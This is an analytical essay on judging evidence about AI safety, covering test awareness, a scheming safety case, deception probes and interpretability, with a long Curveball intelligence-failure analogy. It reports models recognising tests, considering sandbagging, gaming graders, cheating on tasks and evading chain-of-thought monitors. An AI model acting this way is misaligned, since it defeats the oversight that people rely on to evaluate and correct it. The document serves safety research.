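Developers have begun to publish figures on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, describes an audit of about 2,900 investigations, in which one AI model set up scenarios for Sonnet 5 and another scored its behaviour. Sonnet 5 showed more than trivial awareness of being tested in about 6 per cent of the transcripts, substantially more often than earlier models. In one scenario about fraud, its written reasoning referred to "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation".

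Six per cent would be the wrong figure to use for the chance of recognition in the calculation above, because it counts only the tests the model wrote that it had recognised, and it may have recognised others. The recognised tests were also generally the most extreme scenarios, where a severe failure would be most likely to appear, so a clean result is the weakest evidence in those scenarios. If the extreme scenarios had made up a tenth of the audit and included all the recognised tests, the recognition rate among them would have been 60 per cent.

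Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 says it may be in a test more often than some other recent models do, but less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rate. According to a critic of the Opus 4.8 system card, the model raised the possibility of a test in 26.3 per cent of cases in the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage evaluation and in 1.2 per cent of cases in another. Because the rate varies so much between tests, it is meaningful only for a particular model on a particular test.

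More realistic tests seem to help. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 to rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Its ratings distinguished fully simulated conversations from real coding sessions, but did not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios run in a real coding environment. Anthropic also built some tests from real sessions, but notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to build on.

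There is less evidence about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic says the effects it has seen so far are modest, including when it altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Its closest example of a spoiled test involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A version of Sonnet 5 without its usual safeguards recognised that a biological weapons task was probably a test. It considered giving a superficial answer, then decided to make a proper attempt. Testers noticed this because the model wrote out its reasoning.

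### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so they argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it had them:

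1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm.

They supported the first premise by comparing models with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test required the model to do something subversive and then hide the evidence.

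The argument's conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument also seems to have a margin of safety, because either inability would be enough to support the conclusion. However, a model that failed tests on purpose could appear to lack both abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy as described, a standard way to counter the optimism of people who write safety cases. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing the tests, but objected to nearly every part of the argument.

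One argument against the first premise is based on historical accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let the change through without anyone having to hide it.

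CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight, whose loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, while a safety case about scheming concerns deliberate harm, but a saboteur could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake. The premise that a schemer would need exceptional stealth is therefore much weaker than DeepMind's argument requires. The reviewers add that a model might not have to work out its circumstances, since a careless employee could give it the information or the access.

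The reviewers object more strongly to the tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim real support, and that two others counted slightly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time.

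The researchers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They declined to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. That was reasonable, although even rough ratios would have shown readers how weak the support for the second claim was.

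The possibility of sandbagging, or failing tests on purpose, makes the second premise circular. If Gemini lacked situational awareness, its failures were genuine, because it could hardly have recognised the tests and failed them deliberately, but with that awareness it might have done so. The results are therefore most trustworthy if the conclusion is already true. DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. The case would have been stronger if DeepMind had tried to draw out hidden ability or looked for signs of it inside the model.

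The reviewers' broadest objection was that the case rested almost entirely on behavioural tests. Safety engineers in other industries combine testing with analysis of the design, operating experience and checks on the organisation that builds the system. They typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, a test would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure.

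That standard may be too strict for this case. The reviewers judged it as rigorously as a deployment decision would require, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. DeepMind had already raised about half of the objections on the reviewers' detailed list. A research paper can leave such problems open, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a model has to resolve them or explicitly accept the risk.

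Phuong explained what the main claim meant before the review began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind worded the claim broadly on purpose because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption makes the case depend even more on human oversight, and the case offered little support for this oversight beyond the comparison with employees.

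The case also covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for only four months. The argument depended on the models lacking situational awareness and planning abilities, but developers work to improve these abilities because they make a model more useful.

### One test, several scores

The published number can depend on how the testers score a model's behavior, even when everyone agrees on what the model did. For example, one measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon can depend heavily on how the testers count runs in which it cheated.

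In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 56 per cent (45 out of 80) if the testers leave out the cheated tasks, and 65 per cent if cheating counts as success. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the tasks are too long for the model by the first count but within its reach by the other two. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of count can greatly change the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

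An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. When judging danger, however, counting it that way may understate the risk, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. The safest course is to publish the results under each way of counting cheating and check whether the judgement changes.

The unit of counting can matter as much. Kaur gives the example of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 2, which produced a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of these were harmful. Between four and 20 could have been, so the rate per response, which is the rate that concerns users, was between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent.

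### A critique of the Opus 4.8 system card

An online critic of the Opus 4.8 card argues that it is more reassuring than its evidence justifies. The critic does not claim that the model is unsafe, and calls the card thorough and honest about its limits. Some of the objections are stronger than others when checked against the card.

The critic wrongly accuses Anthropic of deciding not to test the model for catastrophic risks because it was less capable overall than another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did run those tests, which covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. The company's policy distinguishes the card for a single model from its Risk Reports, which cover all its models together. Anthropic does not necessarily update those reports with each release.

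The critic has a stronger case about the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" certain groups create such weapons. Under the new version, it meets the threshold if it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model could help significantly without replacing an expert, so falling below the new threshold does not show that Opus 4.8 would have fallen below the old one.

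Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its past arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold would also show that it did not cross the new one. That is easy to accept if the new threshold is higher, but the critic was asking whether a model that crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one. The critic does overlook one way in which the new wording is stricter. The old version concerned weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with comparable effects.

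The most convincing objection concerns safeguards. Anthropic admits in its summary that Opus 4.8 is less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several settings, including against prompt injection, but says that its safeguards close the gap "in practice". The card gives results for adaptive attacks in three settings. These are the shares of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with safeguards on and the models reasoning before they acted:

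| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 25% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Browser use, 10 attempts | 12.4% | 3.9% |

The gap closed only in browser use, and even there the comparison is biased towards the newer model, because the professional attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. In computer use, where the model operates a screen directly, the safeguards made no significant difference against a persistent attacker.

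The critic correctly describes the computer-use result as a fourfold rise, but it comes from only 14 test cases. The attacker broke two of them for the older model and eight for the newer one. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. The newer model is probably less resistant to these attacks, but the test is too small to show precisely how much less.

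In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend of the model's training, but says it did not lead to more unwanted behaviour. The critic also doubts this claim, because the company's measures might not have detected such behaviour.

Anthropic's checks support the critic here. The company had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card with internal company discussions. The model's review described the draft as broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming in training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. Its other tests may have picked up some gaming by accident. To the extent that they could not, a clean result was equally likely with or without gaming, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

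## Weighing evidence from inside an AI model

Adding more prompts to a behavioural test does not help if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Researchers can instead try to examine what produces the behaviour. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a response, and infer from them what the model represents.

People tend to trust such readings for the same reason Allied staffs trusted Ultra. The Germans had not written their messages for the Allies to read, so a decrypt seemed more candid than what a prisoner chose to say. Likewise, a model's activations, unlike its answers, are not meant for an audience, so they seem to show the reasoning behind those answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking someone whether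 he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is not reliable.

Internal evidence could also cover situations that nobody can test. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei uses the example of a watch that ticks normally but is about to break down. Someone who opens it can see the weak part.

Researchers infer a model's thoughts from numbers inside it, using a method that turns those numbers into a conclusion such as "this response is deceptive". Like any other source, that method misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

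### How a linear probe works

One of the simplest methods is the linear probe, a formula that turns a model's activations into a single score. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception, mostly in Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of a few thousand numbers. They trained a probe as follows:

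1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present each statement to the model as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the numbers at one layer for every token in the statement except the last five, and average them into a single list.
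4. Have a computer find the weights that best predict from this list which instruction the model had received.

The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn to recognise false statements. The finished probe is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the *a*'s are the averaged activations, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. To use the probe, a developer calculates the same sum for a new response and raises an alarm if the score passes a chosen threshold. The calculation takes so little computing power that the developer can run it on every response.

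The probe measures how closely the model's activity resembles its activity after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, not whether it is actually deceiving anyone. Natarajan and colleagues believe that their probes detect the intent to deceive, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts the statements were about explained only 2.5 per cent. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

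A probe that detects intent could produce these figures, but so could one that detects pretence. The standard probe, which used the two instructions in step 2, raised many false alarms on harmless fiction, so it was probably detecting both.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's layers of defence

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a scan that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

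His optimism rests on recent progress. Anthropic's researchers have found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can understand, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly. They can trace some chains of features. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin.

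However, Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains a billion, the researchers have found about 3 per cent of them. Suppose a dangerous model contains one revealing concept, which is as likely to be found as any other. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, which is almost no evidence of safety. Researchers may well find important concepts before obscure ones, but nobody knows how much this raises the chance of finding the revealing one.

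Amodei also advises developers to protect this source by treating interpretability like a test set, the data kept out of training to check the result. He says they should be very hesitant to train a model on its internal readings, because the readings would then stop being an independent check. They should also avoid consulting the readings too often during one training run, since each change they make in response leaks a little information into training.

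Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. In May 2025 he argued against both beliefs. He agreed that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but thought people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to check their findings against. Models also contain many messy, special-case rules alongside tidier structure, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to make its internal activity hard to read.

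Nanda's argument is most persuasive on null results. Researchers who find a plan to deceive may be able to demonstrate it to others, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks how much of a model they would need to understand to rule deception out, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. He is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe.

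He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For example, a probe that needs little compute could monitor everything, and each alarm could trigger a check that needs more, such as having another AI model read the first one's reasoning. He pointed out that a reading no more accurate than a behavioural test still adds information if it makes different mistakes.

Nanda wrote this to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction saying that, on a closer reading, Amodei's essay did not explicitly claim that much. Amodei had written in a note that he did not mean to imply interpretability was the only tool for reducing risk.

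Nanda and Amodei still disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, though by less than the exchange suggests. Nanda was writing about superintelligence (systems far more capable than people) and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei wrote about very advanced AI and gave no such figure. A scan that found 95 per cent of serious problems would fit Amodei's description but fall well short of Nanda's. Nanda was also unsure of his forecast, because he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

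### How well the probes detect deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe for all the sets averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard probe. Given 100 pairs of one honest and one deceptive response, the three approaches would put about 69, 72 and 80 pairs in the right order.

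A developer also needs to know how many deceptive responses a probe would catch without raising too many false alarms, and AUC does not give this directly. For a rough idea, suppose that honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of honest responses raise an alarm:

| Probe | Average AUC | Deceptive responses caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
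|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.689 | 5% | 5 | 0.96 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | 7% | 7 | 0.94 |
| Matched after the fact | 0.797 | 12% | 12 | 0.88 |

In this simplified model, the absence of an alarm from even the matched probe is very weak evidence of honesty. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one in 80 of the probe's alarms is correct. That could be good enough for choosing which responses to examine more closely, as in Nanda's scheme, but it would be a poor basis for judging that a response is deceptive.

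Scores also varied widely across the ten sets, which the averages don't show. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest responses tended to score higher than deceptive ones, so an alarm would usually have been weak evidence of honesty. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same part of MASK.

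Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who devised the standard probe, reported AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions on Gemma and got an AUC of 0.518 for sandbagging, little better than guessing.

In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe wrongly classed the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on outright lies correctly classed it as honest. The researchers suspect that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

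The gain of 0.108 is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results partly selects for luck. To check whether luck explained the gain, the researchers split each set in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so luck cannot explain the whole gain.

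They also wrote new scenarios for 16 types of deception, which let them choose the matching probe for each type in advance. The matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. A developer who knew exactly which type to expect and chose the matching probe would therefore have had at least three better probes available half the time.

The developer often won't know what type to expect. Southern Command had the same difficulty in October 2023, with a phone indicator designed for a raid through tunnels. Running all 16 probes would cover more types but raise more false alarms. If each probe independently flagged 1 per cent of honest responses, about 15 per cent of all honest responses would trigger at least one alarm. The real figure would be lower because many probes give similar scores, but that similarity also means the extra probes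 would add less coverage.

Natarajan and colleagues obtained all their AUC figures from one small model having conversations in English. The figures may not apply to a large model working through a long task with software tools.

Better training examples may improve the results. When the researchers trained probes on examples from each set, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Those probes may have learned quirks of each set, but the activations evidently contained enough information to separate the responses. However, developers usually lack examples that resemble the deception they want to catch.

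### Why confirmed cases are hard to obtain

Researchers estimate a deception detector's likelihood ratio by testing it on cases they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

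Strategic deception can be hard to distinguish from habit. A stick insect fools predators without any plan, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants. Researchers have to change the situation to find out which, and see whether the model adjusts to what its reader is likely to believe.

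Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a possible security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described the agent's straight posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. MASK would count this as dishonest, although a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who would most likely send prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers.

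A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it usually continued to say it was Qwen when questioned, so it may have believed this. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing.

Mislabelled cases can make a useless detector look good. Suppose researchers label 100 responses as deceptive, but 80 are role-play and only 20 are strategic deception. A detector that reacts only to role-play would catch 80 per cent of the labelled cases but none of the strategic deception.

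Researchers could settle for detecting statements that a model knows are false, regardless of why it makes them. Examples of such statements are easier to obtain, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Another approach is to give a model a known flaw and see whether investigators find it, much as the American codebreakers planted a false message about Midway. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team introduced a flaw and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Measuring how much the tools helped would require a comparison with teams that lacked them. Smith and colleagues consider deliberately flawed models promising, but warn that it can be just as hard to tell what such a model believes or intends. A model trained to misbehave after a particular phrase may only be reacting to that phrase.

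### Suppressing a model's awareness of a test

So far, internal evidence may have been most useful for fixing behavioural tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model recognised some of its alignment tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an informal account of the case. The model had appeared to show no misalignment. Researchers compared its activations after prompts saying it was in a test with those after prompts saying it was talking to a real user. After they subtracted the difference from its activations, the model seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests.

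Amodei says that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model to make it think nobody was evaluating it, the model became more misaligned. Neither he nor Nanda gives figures, so readers cannot tell how much the original tests understated the danger.

Suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested can reveal the effect of test awareness even when the model doesn't mention the test, whereas Anthropic's count of Claude Sonnet 5 transcripts depends on the model mentioning it. If the model behaves worse without the representation, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on test awareness.

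Altering a model's activations could make it behave worse simply by disrupting it. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in none of 500 scenarios normally, but in 15 when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. To check for disruption, they should make an unrelated change of the same size to its activations. If the model again misbehaves in about 15 scenarios, disruption is enough to explain the result. If it misbehaves in none, the suppressed awareness becomes a much more likely explanation.

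The effect also seems to vary between models, since Anthropic reported modest effects in 2026. Its newer models may behave much the same whether or not they recognise a test, or the alteration may have removed only part of their awareness of being tested. Researchers need to rule out the second explanation before they treat the small effect as reassuring.

Researchers rely less on the internal reading in an experiment like this than when they judge a model by a probe's output. They use the reading to change the test, then judge the model by behaviour that other people can inspect. An internal reading can also suggest why a model did something strange, and researchers can then check that explanation by other means.

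The Sonnet case influenced Nanda, who described in December 2025 how his team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods whose usefulness it can measure on current ones. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic had used to find its millions of features. The team found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than simple methods such as linear probes at detecting a concept researchers had already chosen. This partly supports Amodei's hopes, because a general scan would have to find problems nobody had thought to look for.

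Amodei's position has changed less. In January 2026 he called looking inside a model one of several independent ways to seek safety, and said Anthropic had begun using interpretability to audit models before release. That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he listed interpretability, alignment and testing among the work that would benefit from the extra time.

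In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is close to Nanda's layers of defence. But Amodei had also argued in January that interpretability could in principle show how a model would behave in situations nobody can test, a larger role than Nanda gives it.

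### Written reasoning as a further signal

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People may trust this text as much as a reading of the model's internals, although the model produces it in the same way as its other text. It can still be excellent evidence. Smith and colleagues think that if a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, researchers can usually be confident in labeling the case as deceptive. Testers also learned from written reasoning that Sonnet 5 had considered sandbagging. Current models are much less capable when they cannot write out intermediate steps, so a complicated plan is likely to leave some trace in the chain of thought.

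An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence, because it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. The most sophisticated known examples of deception by AI models all involve written reasoning, but those are also the easiest to find, so they do not show that deception without written reasoning is rare.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks too. The system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls the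 change a "substantial decrease". An innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra therefore deserves less weight as evidence than one from Sol.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is good news if the flagging system catches the same share of each model's misbehaviour. But if each model misbehaved 100 times and the system caught 80 cases for Sol and only 40 for Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags despite behaving no better.

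Evasion of monitoring probably doesn't fully explain Astra's lower figure. OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests where it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its other alignment tests also favoured Astra. Still, anyone comparing the two models needs an estimate of the catch rate for each, especially when OpenAI reports that one is harder to monitor.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Probes could help because they do not depend on what the model writes. But a probe can lose this independence if researchers label its training examples by reading chains of thought. The researchers would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write it down, and the probe could learn to miss the same cases they missed.

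## Counting how many independent sources there are

A developer who relies on both a model's written reasoning and a probe trained on labels from that reasoning has two pieces of evidence but little more than one independent source. Intelligence analysts have the same problem when one person's story reaches them by several routes. The best-documented case is the unreliable Iraqi defector in Gomez's example, code-named Curveball.

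### Curveball's hundred reports

In November 1999 an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq had built biological weapons factories on trucks to hide them from United Nations inspectors. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the BND shared his account with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which shared it with the CIA. CBS News later named the man as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and called him a liar and a poor student.

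Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him. (The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, an account of a Senate committee's findings in July 2004, gives the number as 112.) The Germans would not let American officers question him and said he spoke no English, though he spoke English and Arabic to his German interrogators. They translated his words into German, and Pentagon officers then translated the German back into English.

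Only one American met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA who visited in May 2000 to check him for signs of exposure to the germs he claimed to have worked with. The examination was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The CIA had little else to check his story against. According to PBS (2004), the Senate committee found that the agency had no human sources in Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998, and that US agencies relied too heavily on exiles and foreign services.

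Curveball's reports changed the official view. In the late 1990s, US analysts had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by all the agencies), they wrote with high confidence that Iraq had them, largely because of his reports of mobile factories. Prados quotes a presidential commission that later called the heavy reliance on Curveball the "primary reason" for the mistake.

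This helps with Betts and Gomez's disagreement over whether anyone could have weighed the Iraqi evidence better. On biological weapons, Gomez seems closer to the truth, because the same agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion before Curveball appeared. Assumptions also mattered, because analysts who already expected Iraq to be hiding a programme held a witness who described one to a lower standard.

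### What the analysts took for corroboration

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Powell (2003) described an eyewitness whose account had been "corroborated by other sources", and listed three of them. Their descriptions seem to match the human sources that investigators examined after the war:

| Source, as Powell described him | Reports on mobile facilities | What investigators found |
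|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineer who supervised a factory (Curveball) | About 100 | The CIA recalled them all in 2004 as fabricated |
| Civil engineer | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
| Unnamed source "in a position to know" | 1 | Details still classified in 2005 |
| Iraqi major who had defected | 1 | The DIA had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |

Powell cited four sources, but about 97 per cent of the reports came from one man. Another of the four, a major, should not have been included. The DIA had sent out a warning about him but had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember which report the warning concerned. By July 2002 they were using the report again. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two of the meetings held to prepare Powell's speech, but did not realise that the item under discussion came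 from the major.

Analysts also cited evidence that did not come from informants. By 2002 the CIA had satellite photographs of buildings where Curveball said the trucks were hidden. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that colleagues counted the photographs as corroboration, although they could find no sign of the trucks. But someone who had visited the sites could describe the buildings whether or not anyone made weapons there. The photographs therefore gave almost no evidence about whether anyone did (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

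American contractors confirmed that the design Curveball described would work, which showed that such a factory was possible. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about mobile fermentation. These were better evidence because they did not depend on Curveball, but they showed only that Iraqis had considered the idea. Several foreign services met in 2001 and judged the core of his reporting reliable, but their agreement added little because they were all judging the same man's story.

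Some of the photographs contradicted him. Two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that a wall blocked the route his trailers supposedly took into one site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. That was possible, but people who accept the photographs that fit a story and explain away the ones that don't can't count photographs as support for it.

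In spring 2003, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq that seemed to provide further confirmation. In May, the CIA and the DIA presented them as probable weapons plants. When officials showed Curveball pictures of the trailers, he picked out parts that he said resembled those he had described. This is circular reporting, in which people receive the same claim by another route and mistake it for new support. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

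Similarly, the CIA had three reports from a foreign service that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, and later concluded that all three rested on the same forged papers. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it examined copies. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday 7 July 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA then recalled the three reports, in April 2003.

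### How the doubts got lost

Many people had doubts about Curveball before the speech. By early 2001, CIA officers knew that the Germans were struggling to control him and sometimes could not find him. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his story, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, met a BND representative. Drumheller said the German privately warned him that Curveball might be making things up. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, wrote in his memoir that the representative later denied saying this and had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even if Tenet's version is right, the claim that Curveball's information had been corroborated was much too strong.

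In December Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the supposed confirmation showed only that he knew the places. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and seems to have won the argument. The official who had called the meeting later told investigators that he had understood how much depended on Curveball, so he had in effect done the removal test about seven weeks before the speech. Without Curveball, the assessment would have had one other human source and not much more.

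Most of the others assumed there were more sources. Drumheller at first thought the German's warning was unimportant because he couldn't imagine that the case rested on Curveball. James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's operations directorate, said he had not known Curveball was the dominant source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. When the official who had met Curveball raised his concerns, a CIA analyst told him not to worry because the agency had "multiple sources reporting on the program".

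The checks also depended on one another. DIA officers thought their job was to pass the reports on and that analysts would decide whether to believe them. Analysts could judge whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not establish that Curveball had been where he said he was. An outsider would have seen two groups handle the reports without objecting, although neither had vetted Curveball.

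Powell knew he was taking a risk and spent days at CIA headquarters going through the evidence to remove anything doubtful. Investigators found no sign that anyone told him about the doubts over Curveball or the warning about the major. The day before the speech, the official who had met Curveball objected by e-mail. The deputy head of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". If the deputy was right, Curveball had much less influence on the decision to go to war than on the estimate.

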